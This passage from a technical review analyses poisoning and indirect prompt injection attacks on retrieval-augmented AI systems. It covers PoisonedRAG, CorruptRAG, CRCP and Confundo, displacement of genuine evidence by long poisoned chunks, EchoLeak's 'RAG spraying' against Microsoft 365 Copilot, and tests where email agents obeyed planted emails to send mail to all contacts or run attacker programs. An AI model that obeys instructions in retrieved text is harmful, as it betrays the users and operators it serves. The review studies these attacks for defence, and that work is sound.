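The medium expansion allows a better comparison. Black-box PoisonedRAG had a slightly higher retrieval score there than CorruptRAG's rewritten version, but it succeeded for 11% of questions, compared with 50% for the rewritten version. A passage that explains away the correct answer seems to work better when genuine passages contradict it than one that only asserts a false answer. Across all five medium expansions, the rewritten version succeeded for 47% to 66% of questions. The first version succeeded for only 5% to 18%, although the benchmark's summary gives it as the example of an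 attack that remains effective on expanded corpora.

The benchmark also includes attacks that try to make the system refuse to answer. One of them, AgentPoison, achieved perfect retrieval scores on all five original datasets. It caused refusals for at least 99% of the questions on four of them, but for none on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. An attack that works on most datasets can therefore fail to change the answer on another, even when its passages are retrieved.

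### Newer language models

The models in PoisonedRAG's main tests, including PaLM 2, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna, are several generations old. The benchmark gives some reason to doubt that the 97% success rate would hold for later systems. Black-box PoisonedRAG's retrieval score was 96% in both the benchmark and the original study, but in the benchmark the attack succeeded for only 62% of questions, and the system still answered 27% correctly. The studies also scored answers differently, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the model.

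In tests, newer models have not consistently resisted poisoned passages better than older ones. In the CorruptRAG paper, attacks using one PoisonedRAG passage on Natural Questions succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo, 69% on GPT-4o-mini and 52% on GPT-4o. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the same attack succeeded for 43% to 46% of questions on Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025, and for 22% to 39% on three older models. Qwen3-4B is also the smallest of the four, so its size may explain its weakness better than its age.

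According to the benchmark, models described as state of the art in 2025 were still significantly vulnerable to poisoned context. The 2026 studies by Fasolino and by Lu and colleagues tested only models with at most 8 billion parameters, all released before 2026. Their results are relevant to developers who run small models on their own hardware, but are weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026, which none of these studies tested.

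## What happens when poisoned text fills the space for evidence?

Poisoned text can displace genuine evidence by number or by length. Many poisoned chunks can take the places in the top-k, or a few long ones can use up the evidence budget so that lower-ranked chunks don't fit. As poisoned passages displaced genuine ones, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 48% with one poisoned passage among the five that the model received to 100% with five. Displacement by length depends on what context assembly does with a chunk that doesn't fit. The evidence on length comes from systems that lost genuine passages without any attacker, so it shows a weakness but not how often an attack on it would succeed.

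### Poisoned chunks in every place

Zou and colleagues tested how PoisonedRAG's success depends on the number of poisoned passages among the five the model reads. The table gives the attack success rate for the black-box version, with PaLM 2 generating the answers.

| Dataset | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
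| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

The white-box version had similar success rates of 35% to 51% with one poisoned passage and 93% to 97% with five. With about 100 questions per dataset, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The first poisoned passage has the largest effect. On Natural Questions, the second added 28 points and the remaining three added 24 in total. Zou and colleagues suspect that when most of the passages are genuine, the model can still answer some questions from those. Each extra poisoned passage replaced a genuine one, so the test can't separate the effect of repeating the false claim from the effect of losing genuine evidence.

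Changing k helps to separate these two effects. Let N be the number of poisoned passages that the attacker adds for a question. The largest share of the top-k that they can take is

min(N, k) / k

If the retriever returns all five poisoned passages written for a question, they make up 100% of the retrieved passages at k = 5, 25% at k = 20 and 10% at k = 50, where k is the number of passages retrieved. PoisonedRAG's results follow the same pattern. The attack's success rate stayed high while k was no larger than N, the number of poisoned passages per question. It fell as k rose further, because the retriever had already returned nearly all the poisoned passages and the ones it added were mostly genuine. When Zou and colleagues kept k at 5 and varied N, the success rate rose until N reached 5 and then levelled off.

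When k rose from 5 to 50, the black-box attack's success rate on HotpotQA questions fell from 99% to 41%, and the white-box attack's fell from 94% to 43%. The model received about five false accounts in both cases, so the 45 genuine passages added at k = 50 must have caused the drop. The model may have found the correct answer in some of those passages, or the longer context may have made the false accounts less prominent.

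A success rate of 41% is still high for text that fills a tenth of the places. One likely reason is that most of the 45 genuine passages had little to do with the question, so they didn't contradict the attacker. The CorruptRAG study found that often fewer than three of the top five passages are relevant. Lower-ranked passages are usually even less relevant.

Raising k therefore helps only if genuine passages fill the new places, and it helps most if those passages answer the question. The attacker can fill those places too. At k = 50, the attack's success rose again when Zou and colleagues added more poisoned passages. Fifty passages for one question would be only about 0.001% of HotpotQA's 5.2 million passages, and they would be easy to write with a language model.

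Adding accurate text on the subject to the corpus can help even if k, the number of passages retrieved, stays the same, as it did in the expanded corpora of the 13-attack benchmark. This approach and increasing k both work better against some poisoned passages than others. A larger k did little against CorruptRAG, whose passages explain away the correct answer.

### The cost of a larger k

Giving a model more retrieved passages can make ordinary answers worse, but there may be some room to add passages before that happens. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, tested a system that answers questions from long records. It retrieves 128 chunks of 256 tokens, reranks them and passes 15 to the model. It scored 48.3% on MemoryAgentBench, a set of 2,071 questions. Passing on 5, 10, 30 or 60 chunks instead changed the score by less than 1.3 points, but passing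 on 120 lowered it by 14.6 points.

Going from 5 chunks to 60 would reduce the maximum share of five poisoned chunks from 100% to 8%. In this test, that change would have reduced accuracy only slightly, though the model would have had to process up to 12 times as much evidence. Much of the loss at 120 chunks came from tasks that require the model to resolve conflicting information. A poisoned context also contains conflicting information, so a very large k might weaken the model on the kind of task that matters most here. Bao and colleagues planted no false text, so they did not test this directly.

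The evidence budget can also cancel the benefit of a larger k. If every chunk has 500 tokens and the budget is 4,000, only eight chunks fit. Without a reranker, the model receives the same eight chunks whether the retriever returns 8 or 50. A reranker could choose a better eight from the 50.

An attacker can fill several places with one document. With OpenAI's default chunks of 800 tokens and overlap of 400, a document of 8,400 tokens produces 20 chunks, as many as OpenAI's file-search tool passed on by default. The document would take all 20 places for one question only if every chunk outranked the genuine ones. An attacker can also use the chunks to cover many subjects, as in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

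### A worked example of displacement by length

Suppose the pump manufacturer's assistant has room for 4,000 tokens of evidence. For a question about the warranty, the retriever finds five genuine chunks of 500 tokens each. They total 2,500 tokens, so all of them fit. An attacker then adds a chunk of 3,600 tokens, and the retriever ranks it first.

After this chunk, 400 tokens of the budget remain, and the next genuine chunk needs 500. If context assembly stops at the first chunk that doesn't fit, no genuine chunk reaches the model. Skipping that chunk and trying the next gives the same result, because all the genuine chunks are too long. If context assembly truncates the chunk instead, the model receives 400 tokens of one genuine chunk. If it limits every chunk to 500 tokens before packing, all six fit and use 3,000 tokens.

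The table also shows what happens if the poisoned chunk ranks third, or if it ranks first but is longer than the whole budget.

| Packing rule | 3,600 tokens, ranked first | 3,600 tokens, ranked third | 4,500 tokens, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first chunk that doesn't fit | Poisoned chunk only | Two genuine chunks | Nothing |
| Skip a chunk that doesn't fit | Poisoned chunk only | Five genuine chunks | Five genuine chunks |
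| Truncate a chunk that doesn't fit | Poisoned chunk and 400 tokens of a genuine one | Two genuine chunks and 3,000 tokens of the poisoned one | 4,000 tokens of the poisoned chunk |
| Limit every chunk to 500 tokens | Five genuine chunks and 500 poisoned tokens | Five genuine chunks and 500 poisoned tokens | Five genuine chunks and 500 poisoned tokens |

Under the stopping rule, a poisoned chunk that is too long to fit can keep genuine text out of the prompt without entering it, because packing ends when the assembler reaches that chunk. The model then has less evidence or none, and an operator who inspects the prompt will find no poisoned text. Skipping the chunk prevents this, but doesn't help when a long poisoned chunk ranks first and just fits.

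More generally, let B be the budget, L the length of a poisoned chunk that ranks first, and c the length of each genuine chunk. If L is no larger than B, the number of whole genuine chunks for which there is room is

⌊(B − L) / c⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the example, this is zero as soon as L exceeds 3,500 tokens.

A limit on chunk length forces an attacker to use more chunks. If no chunk can exceed 500 tokens, the attacker needs eight poisoned chunks instead of one, all ranked above the genuine ones, to fill the 4,000-token budget. But the limit also shortens long genuine chunks and may cut off the part that contains the answer.

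### Packing rules in published systems

Several systems from 2026 use versions of these rules, though their developers designed them for ordinary use, not to resist an attacker. *NativeScope* (2026) describes a retrieval method with a budget of 1,024 tokens. It adds chunks in order of rank and stops when the next one would exceed the budget, without truncating that chunk or trying shorter ones further down. If such a system indexed a chunk longer than 1,024 tokens and ranked it first, the context would be left empty.

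*MemStrata* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about past conversations and uses the skipping rule with a budget of 24,000 tokens. The system adds text in groups. If a group would exceed the budget, the system skips the whole group, and smaller groups further down the ranking may still fit. An attacker needs more text to fill a larger budget, but the skipping rule itself doesn't stop one very long group from taking most of the space.

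The system in *MemFlow* (2026) limits each chunk to 300 words when extracting a specific fact, 200 when checking constraints and 150 when tracking how something has changed. It does not limit chunk length for summaries or for resolving conflicts between sources. One long chunk could therefore take up much of the 6,000-token budget for resolving a conflict, a task where the model particularly needs to see more than one source.

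When chunks overlap, *NativeScope* and *MemStrata* both remove text that an earlier chunk has already supplied, so repeated text uses the budget only once. In the example of an 8,400-token document that produces 20 chunks, removing the overlap would reduce the tokens used from 16,000 to 8,400. This leaves space for genuine evidence if the system also considers chunks below the top 20.

### Evidence lost without an attacker

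In their June 2026 review, Palanisamy and colleagues call context construction "critical but underexplored" as a target. They describe attackers who fill most of the prompt with long text, or who exploit fixed budgets, simple packing rules and truncation points. Such attacks are hard to detect, they explain, because each document may look harmless and relevant by itself, and the damage comes from how the documents compete for space. Their discussion doesn't measure how well these attacks work, and neither do PoisonedRAG's tests, because its false accounts are only about 30 words long.

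Ordinary failures give some idea of the possible damage. *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) reports one in an earlier version of a retrieval engine, which reserved half of its 4,000-token context budget for passages from documents. The engine added passages until one didn't fit, then stopped. When the first passage was longer than 2,000 tokens, the model received no document text.

This happened with realistic data from LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. One conversation runs to about 14,000 characters, or 3,500 tokens at roughly four characters per token, which is well over the limit. The model replied that it had no information on questions whose answers the retriever had already found. After Rajah repaired the engine, every language model in the comparison scored five to nine points higher on the same questions.

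The loss was greater on ECT-QA, which asks about companies' earnings calls. The retriever returned 48 chunks for a question, but most didn't fit. After the repair, the score on 78 questions rose from 0.385 to 0.718. On questions that compare several companies, and so need several passages, it rose from 0.200 to 0.500.

The repair made the engine truncate a passage that doesn't fit instead of discarding it, and removed the default limit on retrieved text. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so it doesn't show how much truncation alone would have recovered. The results also come from one developer's tests of one engine, but they show that a packing rule can nearly halve a system's score even when the retriever works as intended.

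Rajah first tested explanations based on retrieval coverage, the wording of refusals and the dates attached to facts, but none was correct. The retrieval measurements couldn't reveal the problem because they counted what the retriever had found, not what reached the model. An operator under attack could make the same mistake. Rajah recommends recording how much retrieved text reaches the prompt, which would make a sudden loss visible whatever its cause.

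*Recall Is Not Enough* (Bala, 2026) measured this loss under a much smaller budget of 160 tokens. The tests used 500 HotpotQA questions, a 3-billion-parameter language model and several packing methods. In 7,739 cases, the retriever had found every passage needed for the answer. In 27% of these, the answer no longer appeared in the text the model received.

The model gave exactly the right answer in 50% of the cases where the answer remained after packing and in 11% of those where it didn't. The 27% figure slightly overstates the loss, since a minority of the missing answers were present but worded differently. It also doesn't estimate the loss in systems with budgets of thousands of tokens, because a 160-token budget holds only a few sentences. A poisoned chunk could create a similar shortage in a larger budget by taking up most of it.

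Shortening the text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bala compared simple packing, which adds text in order of relevance until the budget is full, with a tool that compresses the same text to fit. Simple packing scored 0.400 and compression scored 0.326 on F1, which measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct one. Compression had often removed the answer. A limit on chunk length could also remove it by keeping the wrong part of a genuine chunk.

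A study that measures appeared@k before packing may count a poisoned passage that never reaches the model. Appeared@k also doesn't measure whether the genuine passages in the top-k reached the model. To measure flooding, a study would need to compare the genuine text in the final prompt with and without the attack.

### Would a long chunk rank highly?

An attacker who relies on length will find it harder to get the text retrieved, because the retriever gives each chunk only one vector to represent all of its text. If a long chunk contains a short passage about the warranty among pages on other subjects, the passage moves the vector only slightly towards a warranty question. The long chunk should then rank below a short one that deals only with the warranty.

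A simplified calculation shows how large this dilution could be. Suppose a chunk's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, all of length 1. A share s of them point in the same direction as the question's vector, and the rest point in a single direction at right angles to it. Then

cosine similarity with the question = s / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

If 500 of the 3,600 tokens concern the warranty, s is 0.14 and the similarity is 0.16. A chunk only about the warranty would score 1. The dilution is weaker in a model that places all texts close together. If the unrelated text had a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the question instead of 0, the long chunk would score 0.77, still below the 0.85 to 0.91 of the best genuine passages in the two examples from E5.

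At moderate lengths, dilution may matter little. Bao and colleagues tested chunks of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens, and the overall score stayed between 48.0% and 48.4%. On tasks that mainly require finding the right information, the score was 70.5% with the shortest chunks and 66.3% with the longest, which is consistent with some dilution. But the system gave the model 15 chunks in every case, so longer chunks also meant more text, which may have hidden part of the effect.

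Three poisoned chunks of 1,024 tokens each take up 3,072 of the 4,000 tokens in the example budget, leaving room for only one whole genuine chunk. An attacker who can place several chunks of moderate length therefore doesn't need a very long one.

Dilution also doesn't protect against a long chunk that stays on one subject. A 3,600-token text about only the pump's warranty has no unrelated material to pull its vector away from the question, though it may still rank below a short chunk that answers the question directly.

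Some pipelines search small chunks but return the larger section containing the matching chunk, so that the model sees the surrounding text. The ranking depends only on the small chunk, so a 100-token paragraph that closely matches the question can bring in a 3,600-token section. The rest of the section uses up the context budget without affecting the score. Limiting the size of indexed chunks doesn't prevent this unless the system also limits how much it returns.

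The embedding model's input limit can have a similar effect. Many BERT-based models accept at most 512 tokens. If the software cuts a 3,600-token chunk to that length before embedding it but stores the full text, the vector represents only the first 512 tokens. The other 3,088 don't dilute the vector but still count towards the evidence budget. Splitting documents into chunks that fit the model's limit avoids this mismatch.

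A chunk may also reach the candidate list without an embedding close to the question's. Rajah's engine identifies the people, companies and other named things that match a question, then adds chunks that mention them, even if those chunks didn't match the question. It ranks the added chunks by how many of the matched names they contain. A longer chunk has room for more names, so length could help it here instead of hurting it.

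### Position and repetition

The order of the evidence can matter even when all of it fits in the context. Language models often use information at the beginning or end of a long context more reliably than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". Palanisamy and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this effect by getting misleading text into the positions that influence the model most.

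When a pipeline packs chunks in order of rank, top-ranked poisoned passages get the favourable position at the start, and many of the genuine passages that a larger k adds end up in the middle. This may be one reason why PoisonedRAG still succeeded for 41% of HotpotQA questions at k = 50. Zou and colleagues did not vary the order of the retrieved passages, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

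Each poisoned passage in PoisonedRAG combines text that gets it retrieved with a false account. Putting the retrieval text after the false account instead of before it changed the success rate by at most three points across three datasets and both versions of the attack. This suggests that the order within a short passage matters little for PoisonedRAG, but the experiment didn't test the effect of position in a long context.

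The effect of repetition is also hard to separate from that of displacement. The rise from 48% to 100% on Natural Questions combines the two, since the model received more copies of the false claim and fewer genuine passages. On HotpotQA, one poisoned passage among five succeeded for 54% of questions, while five among 50 succeeded for 41%, which suggests that repetition can't fully make up for a large amount of genuine text. A controlled test would keep the genuine passages the same and vary only the number of poisoned ones.

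Some packing rules reduce repetition for reasons unrelated to security, such as saving space. The system in *MemFlow* drops a chunk if its Jaccard similarity to another is at least 0.85. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. This rule removes near-copies, but separately written accounts of the same false claim may share much less of their wording. Zou and colleagues found that removing exact duplicates did not affect PoisonedRAG, because GPT-4 had written each account differently.

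Removing repeated text can also affect ordinary accuracy. When Bao and colleagues removed repeated conversation turns from the evidence, their system's overall score fell by 2.4 points. In Bala's tests, by contrast, a packing method that favours text unlike what it has already chosen had an F1 score of 0.410, slightly above the 0.400 for simple packing. The effect probably depends on whether the repeated text also contains information needed for the answer.

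Repetition can influence the ranking as well as the answer. Rajah's engine extracts statements about how named things are related and counts how many separate chunks contain each statement. It treats this count as a sign of corroboration and uses it to break ties between statements. That is reasonable if the chunks come from independent writers, but the engine would also treat five documents from one attacker as five sources.

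## Do the attacks survive real pipelines?

Attacks designed for a bare retriever can lose most of their effect when the pipeline also splits documents into chunks and reranks them, but an attacker who plans for those steps can recover nearly all of it. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier attacks, which succeeded for 84% to 96% of questions when the pipeline had only a retriever. With chunking and a reranker added, those attacks succeeded for 12% to 37%, while a new attack designed for both steps succeeded for 89% to 96%. In other researchers' tests of poisoned text on working applications, the results depended heavily on what the attacker wanted the system to do.

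### Where the cuts fall

Chunking can separate the two parts of a PoisonedRAG passage, the copy of the question and the false account that follows it.

Suppose an attacker hides a 60-token passage of this kind in a long web page, and the pipeline cuts the page into chunks of 128 tokens with no overlap. If the cut falls just after the question, the first chunk matches the user's query but makes no claim about the answer. The second contains the false account without the words that would have raised its rank. For a passage of L tokens at a random position and chunks of C tokens, where L is no larger than C,

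chance of a cut inside the passage = (L − 1) / C

which is 46% here.

Developers overlap chunks to avoid splitting genuine passages, which also helps keep poisoned ones intact. With OpenAI's defaults, a new 800-token chunk starts every 400 tokens, so any passage of up to 400 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. But a 60-token passage makes up less than a tenth of an 800-token chunk, so the surrounding text dilutes it.

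Neither problem arises if the passage enters the corpus as its own short document. At the pump manufacturer, a closed support ticket of 60 tokens would become a single chunk containing nothing else.

### What a reranker looks for

Because a reranker reads the question and a chunk together, it can compare their individual words. The retriever compares only two finished vectors.

Reranking matters most for HotFlip's meaningless strings, which may rank first with the retriever but low with the reranker because they answer nothing. A readable false answer can still rank high, since the reranker scores whether a chunk seems to answer the question, not whether the answer is true.

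### Earlier attacks and a chunk-aware one

Nie and colleagues call their attack CRCP, for chunk-aware and rerank-consistent poisoning. A language model first drafts text in which each part, read alone, discusses the question and supports the attacker's answer. A search guided by gradients then replaces tokens to maximise

λ₁ L_ret + λ₂ L_rr + λ₃ L_coh − λ₄ L_boundary

The first term, L_ret, is the chunks' similarity to the question, averaged over several ways of cutting the document. L_rr is the reranker's score. L_coh measures how closely the individual words of a chunk, each read in context, match the question. L_boundary is the change in similarity when the cut moves by a random distance, and subtracting it favours text whose similarity depends little on where the cuts fall. The weights λ₁ to λ₄ set the importance of each term.

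The attacker doesn't need to know the target's chunk size. In the main tests, though, the attacker has substitute models of the same type as the target's, including a reranker. The table shows the range of attack success rates across three datasets and six language models.

| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
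| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| CRCP | 90–96% | 89–96% |

In the fuller pipeline, the earlier attacks also caused a smaller drop in accuracy. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the system answered 45% of questions correctly without an attack, 40% under PoisonedRAG and 14% under CRCP.

To measure the effect of chunking alone, Nie and colleagues divided the best chunk's similarity to the question by the whole document's similarity to it. A ratio of 1 means that chunking did not lower the similarity. With chunks of 128 characters, the median ratio was between 0.30 and 0.34 for the three earlier attacks and 0.81 for CRCP.

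These figures are hard to reconcile with PoisonedRAG as published. Its passages contain a question and an account of about 30 words, perhaps 240 characters in total. A 512-character chunk would hold the whole passage and give a value of 1, but the reported figures imply a median of about 0.71. Even a 128-character chunk would usually hold the question and the first words of the account, so it should match the question well. The test documents were probably longer than the originals, in which case the results overstate how much chunking weakens short poisoned passages.

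The chunks were also small, at most 512 characters (roughly 130 tokens), compared with OpenAI's default of 800 tokens. CRCP did worse with smaller chunks, with a success rate of about 80% to 86% at 128 characters. Its success rate fell to between 70% and 77% with late chunking, which embeds the whole document before dividing it so that each chunk's vector reflects the surrounding text.

Nie and colleagues say the reranker's score is the most important part of their objective, but their results don't clearly support this. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, removing the reranker term lowered CRCP's success from 92% to 56%, while removing the coherence term lowered it to 43%. Reducing the reranker term to a quarter of its usual weight gave 45%, which is worse than removing it. They also state that an attack tuned on one reranker transfers well to others of the same type, but the table they cite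 compares versions of the objective, not different rerankers. The study is good evidence that tests on a bare retriever can mislead, but another group needs to confirm the exact size of the drop.

### Poison trained to survive cutting and rewording

*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows less and cannot query the target system. The attacker doesn't know the system's chunk size, retriever or language model. For each target question, the attacker hides one piece of text of at most 40 tokens in an otherwise ordinary document.

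A language model with 0.6 billion parameters writes this text. Hu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's parameters to increase a numerical reward. The reward is higher if three substitute retrievers rank the text well, a substitute language model gives the attacker's answer, the text reads fluently, and it still works for paraphrases of the question. To prepare for chunking, the training splits each text at a random point and rewards the better piece, so the model learns to write text in which at least one part works alone.

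The main tests used 128-token chunks and passed three to the language model. When Llama 3 8B answered questions about the Harry Potter books, Confundo succeeded on 88% of them and AuthChain, the next-best attack, on 54%. AuthChain's passages average 115 words, or about 150 tokens, so the pipeline would cut a typical one at least once. Evidently an attack can still work after being cut, though it may be weaker.

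When Confundo was not trained to handle chunking and rewording, its text was retrieved for 91% of questions instead of 100%, and its success rate fell from 88% to 59%. Most of the loss therefore occurred after retrieval, possibly because the retrieved pieces no longer supported the attacker's claim.

Larger chunks made Confundo slightly less successful and some other attacks more successful. Hu and colleagues explain that larger chunks are less likely to split a poisoned passage but dilute a short one with more genuine text. An operator therefore can't rely on one chunk size to weaken every attack.

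Rewording the questions made a larger difference. Confundo's success fell by 7%, while the other attacks lost a further 40% to 50%. Sui and colleagues, who also counted only the attacker's chosen answer as a success, found a large fall for CtrlRAG too. Choi and colleagues used a looser measure and found a smaller one.

Hu and colleagues' results on reranking appear to contradict those of Nie and colleagues. Hu and colleagues found that, with a reranker in the pipeline, Confundo still succeeded for 78% of questions and AuthChain for 55%. They attribute this to chunk order having little effect on the answer, which suggests that their reranker only rearranged chunks the model would have read anyway. Nie and colleagues' reranker chose a few chunks from a larger set, so it could exclude a poisoned one. The studies also tested mostly different attacks.

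Hu and colleagues suggest a protective use for the same technique. They built a homepage for an invented academic and added poisoned text that visitors could not see but scraping software would collect. A RAG system correctly answered 40 questions about the academic using the unprotected page, but only two of them using the protected one. Because the academic was invented, the system could not get the answers from the model's memory or any other source.

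### Ten passages in a chat application

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their GASLITE attack on OpenWebUI, a chat application that people can run on their own computers. They kept its default settings, which used MiniLM as the embedding model and passed three chunks to the language model. They chose GPT-4o-mini to write the answers. The corpus was the text of the seven Harry Potter books.

Ben-Tov and Sharif reused the ten passages they had optimised for MiniLM on Harry Potter queries from MS MARCO, each carrying the same negative opinion of the character. They inserted these at random places in the first book. OpenWebUI then split the books into chunks in its usual way, often combining part of a poisoned passage with genuine text. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions about how the books portray Harry Potter and judged the sentiment of the answers. Ben-Tov and Sharif checked its judgements by hand.

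| Text added to the books | Poisoned text retrieved | Answer negative about the character |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| The negative opinion alone | 5% | 0% |
| The opinion with optimised words | 65% | 35% |

With 20 questions, the two highest rates each have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The optimised words still made a large difference, since the opinion was retrieved for only one question without them.

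Retrieval was more successful here than in the earlier test on MS MARCO, where ten passages on a known topic reached MiniLM's top ten for an average of 38% of queries. The books are a far smaller corpus than MS MARCO's 8.8 million web passages. The questions also suited the attack. For example, one was whether Harry Potter is egotistic, and the planted opinion was that he is self-absorbed.

The poisoned text reached the model for 13 questions, but only 7 answers turned negative. In the other 6 cases, the model apparently processed the opinion, but its answer did not reflect it. The planted message was an opinion with no argument or evidence. The other retrieved chunks could also contain genuine text from the books.

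Even the negative answers didn't necessarily endorse the attacker's view. In one of Ben-Tov and Sharif's examples, the model wrote that the context presents Harry Potter as self-absorbed, then added that readers' opinions vary. Passages written to persuade, such as CorruptRAG's, might change answers more often once retrieved, but they would still have to survive chunking, and this test did not include them.

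### One email in a full mailbox

Poisoned text can also contain instructions for the model to follow, an attack called indirect prompt injection. Many studies of it skip the retrieval stage by placing the malicious text directly in the model's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues required the text to be retrieved first.

The attacker adds one item to the corpus, cannot read the rest, and knows the question the user will ask. The attacker doesn't have the embedding model's weights but can send it texts and receive their vectors. The attack places a short string, usually ten tokens, before the malicious message. It draws strings at random, keeps those that bring the whole text closest to the question, and makes their tokens more likely in the next draw. This takes up to 150,000 requests per question, which cost $0.21 with OpenAI's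 cheaper embedding model.

Chang and colleagues tested retrieval on 11 public collections, with 100 questions from each. Without the added string, the malicious text never reached the top five. With a string of five to ten tokens, it reached the top five for nearly every question in seven collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder and needed about 15 tokens to get it there for typically more than 80% of questions.

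The quality of the competing passages affected whether the attack succeeded, but the size of the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and 0.82 when it failed. A corpus with several good answers to a question is therefore harder to attack on that question.

In a further test, the attack reached the top five for at least 90% of questions on all eight embedding models, including three commercial ones. But it depends on access to the embedding model the pipeline uses. Strings made with other models reached the top five on OpenAI's model for at most 30% of questions. The string's position also mattered. On OpenAI's model, a string optimised for the start of a text succeeded for 80% of questions when placed there, but for almost none when placed 20 tokens further in. Chunking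 could have the same effect if it puts other text before the string. Most of the other models were less sensitive to position.

To test the whole sequence, Chang and colleagues used a mailbox from the Enron corpus, a public collection of real company emails. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions that the mailbox's owner might often ask, such as a request to summarise emails about a procedure. For each question, the attacker planted one email. Some systems had a single AI agent that could search emails, send them and run programs, while others divided the work among several agents.

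The table shows the results for emails that combined the optimised string with a copy of the question. Each rate comes from ten questions with five repetitions.

| Set-up and attacker's aim | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One agent: give the attacker's answer | 16% | 4% |
| One agent: add the attacker's link to an email | 84% | 74% |
| One agent: send emails to every contact | 98% | 84% |
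| One agent: run the attacker's program | 2% | 22% |
| Several agents: run the attacker's program | 80% | 36% |

The email reached the top five in at least 98% of trials in every row, although the agents often reworded the user's question before searching. The differences between rows therefore come almost entirely from what happened after retrieval. The highest success rate for running the attacker's program was 80%, which the paper's abstract gives as "over 80%". With the same model and a single agent, the rate was 2%.

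Chang and colleagues suggest a reason for this difference. When several agents share the work, the agent that runs the program receives it from another agent and never sees the original email, so it may treat the program as safe. Optimised strings did not always help. With GPT-4o-mini and several agents, an email that only copied the question succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 36% for the combined version.

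The corpora in these tests are realistic, but the pipeline is simple. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test reranking or a combination of keyword and embedding search. Nie and colleagues' results suggest that a reranker would exclude some of these emails, especially when the message has little to do with the question. An email that also copies the question might be more likely to get past the reranker.

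### EchoLeak and text that covers many topics

The attacker in the Enron test knows the question, but an outsider who emails a company usually doesn't. The researchers who found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, faced this difficulty. Copilot answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chat messages. Outsiders can't use it, but they can add text to what it searches by sending an email.

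In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) explains the retrieval part of the attack on behalf of the Aim Security team that found the flaw. An attacker could study a company, guess what employees will ask and write an email on that subject. Ravia reports that such an email has a relatively poor retrieval rate, because it occupies one point in the embedding space and only questions near that point retrieve it.

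In response, the team spread the malicious text over many points, which Ravia calls "RAG spraying". An attacker can do this with many emails or with one long email that the system cuts into chunks. The team chose the long email and gave it sections on common workplace subjects, such as staff induction and leave, each with the same instructions. Some chunk was then likely to be close to an employee's question, whichever subject it was about.

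The EchoLeak team did not know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether it used embeddings, so they grouped likely questions by subject and wrote ordinary headings. This grouping is a cruder version of the clustering that GASLITE uses to divide queries among several passages.

Chunking helped this attack by splitting an email on a dozen subjects into a dozen separate search candidates, each with its own copy of the instructions. A single vector for the whole email would have matched none of the subjects well. CRCP also relies on chunks being separate candidates, and makes each one complete in itself.

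Ravia reports that the email was retrieved for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate and no comparison with an email on a single topic. EchoLeak therefore shows that the method worked on a widely used commercial product whose retrieval system the attackers could not inspect, but not how often it would have worked in an ordinary employee's mailbox, where genuine emails on the same subjects would compete with the attackers' email for retrieval.

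*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Aim Security's researchers told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, with no action needed from customers. The public advisory followed on 11 June under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The researchers knew of no affected customers, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

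### Demonstrations and attacks in use

Researchers exploited EchoLeak, a flaw in a product that companies were using, then reported it privately and published the details after the fix. Chang and colleagues list it among "real-world incidents", and the full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind. These descriptions are accurate in that the product was in use.

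Choi and colleagues tested their attack on ChatGPT and Perplexity, but they wrote the poisoned pages and asked the questions themselves. The OpenWebUI and Enron tests are further from actual use, because the researchers also built the corpus and set up the system. These tests show what an attacker could do, but they don't estimate how many attackers try it or how often they succeed outside an experiment.

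Microsoft's statement is evidence about only one flaw in one product. For other systems, a lack of reported attacks would be weak evidence that none had occurred. A user who receives a false answer about a pump's warranty has little reason to suspect a poisoned support ticket, because language models also make mistakes without one. To confirm an attack, the operator would need to find the planted document and show that the retriever returned it for the user's question and that it changed the answer. That requires records of which chunks entered each prompt and a copy of the corpus as it stood when the user asked.

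## Can poisoned passages be recognised before they reach the model?

Filters can recognise most passages that an attacker has optimised by machine, because their text is measurably unusual. They are much worse at catching readable false statements about the subject of the question. Filters also reject some genuine passages, and how much harm this does depends on whether the operator screens the whole corpus or only the results of each search.

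### Ten poisoned passages among a million

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000,000 passages, ten of them poisoned. A filter catches all ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the genuine passages. If the operator screens the whole corpus at ingestion, then

genuine passages flagged = 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

Only ten of the roughly 1,010 flagged passages, or 1%, are poisoned. Checking them all by hand at two minutes each would take about 34 hours. Deleting them unchecked would remove about a thousand genuine passages, probably not at random. For example, a filter that reacts to unusual wording would tend to remove parts lists and error codes.

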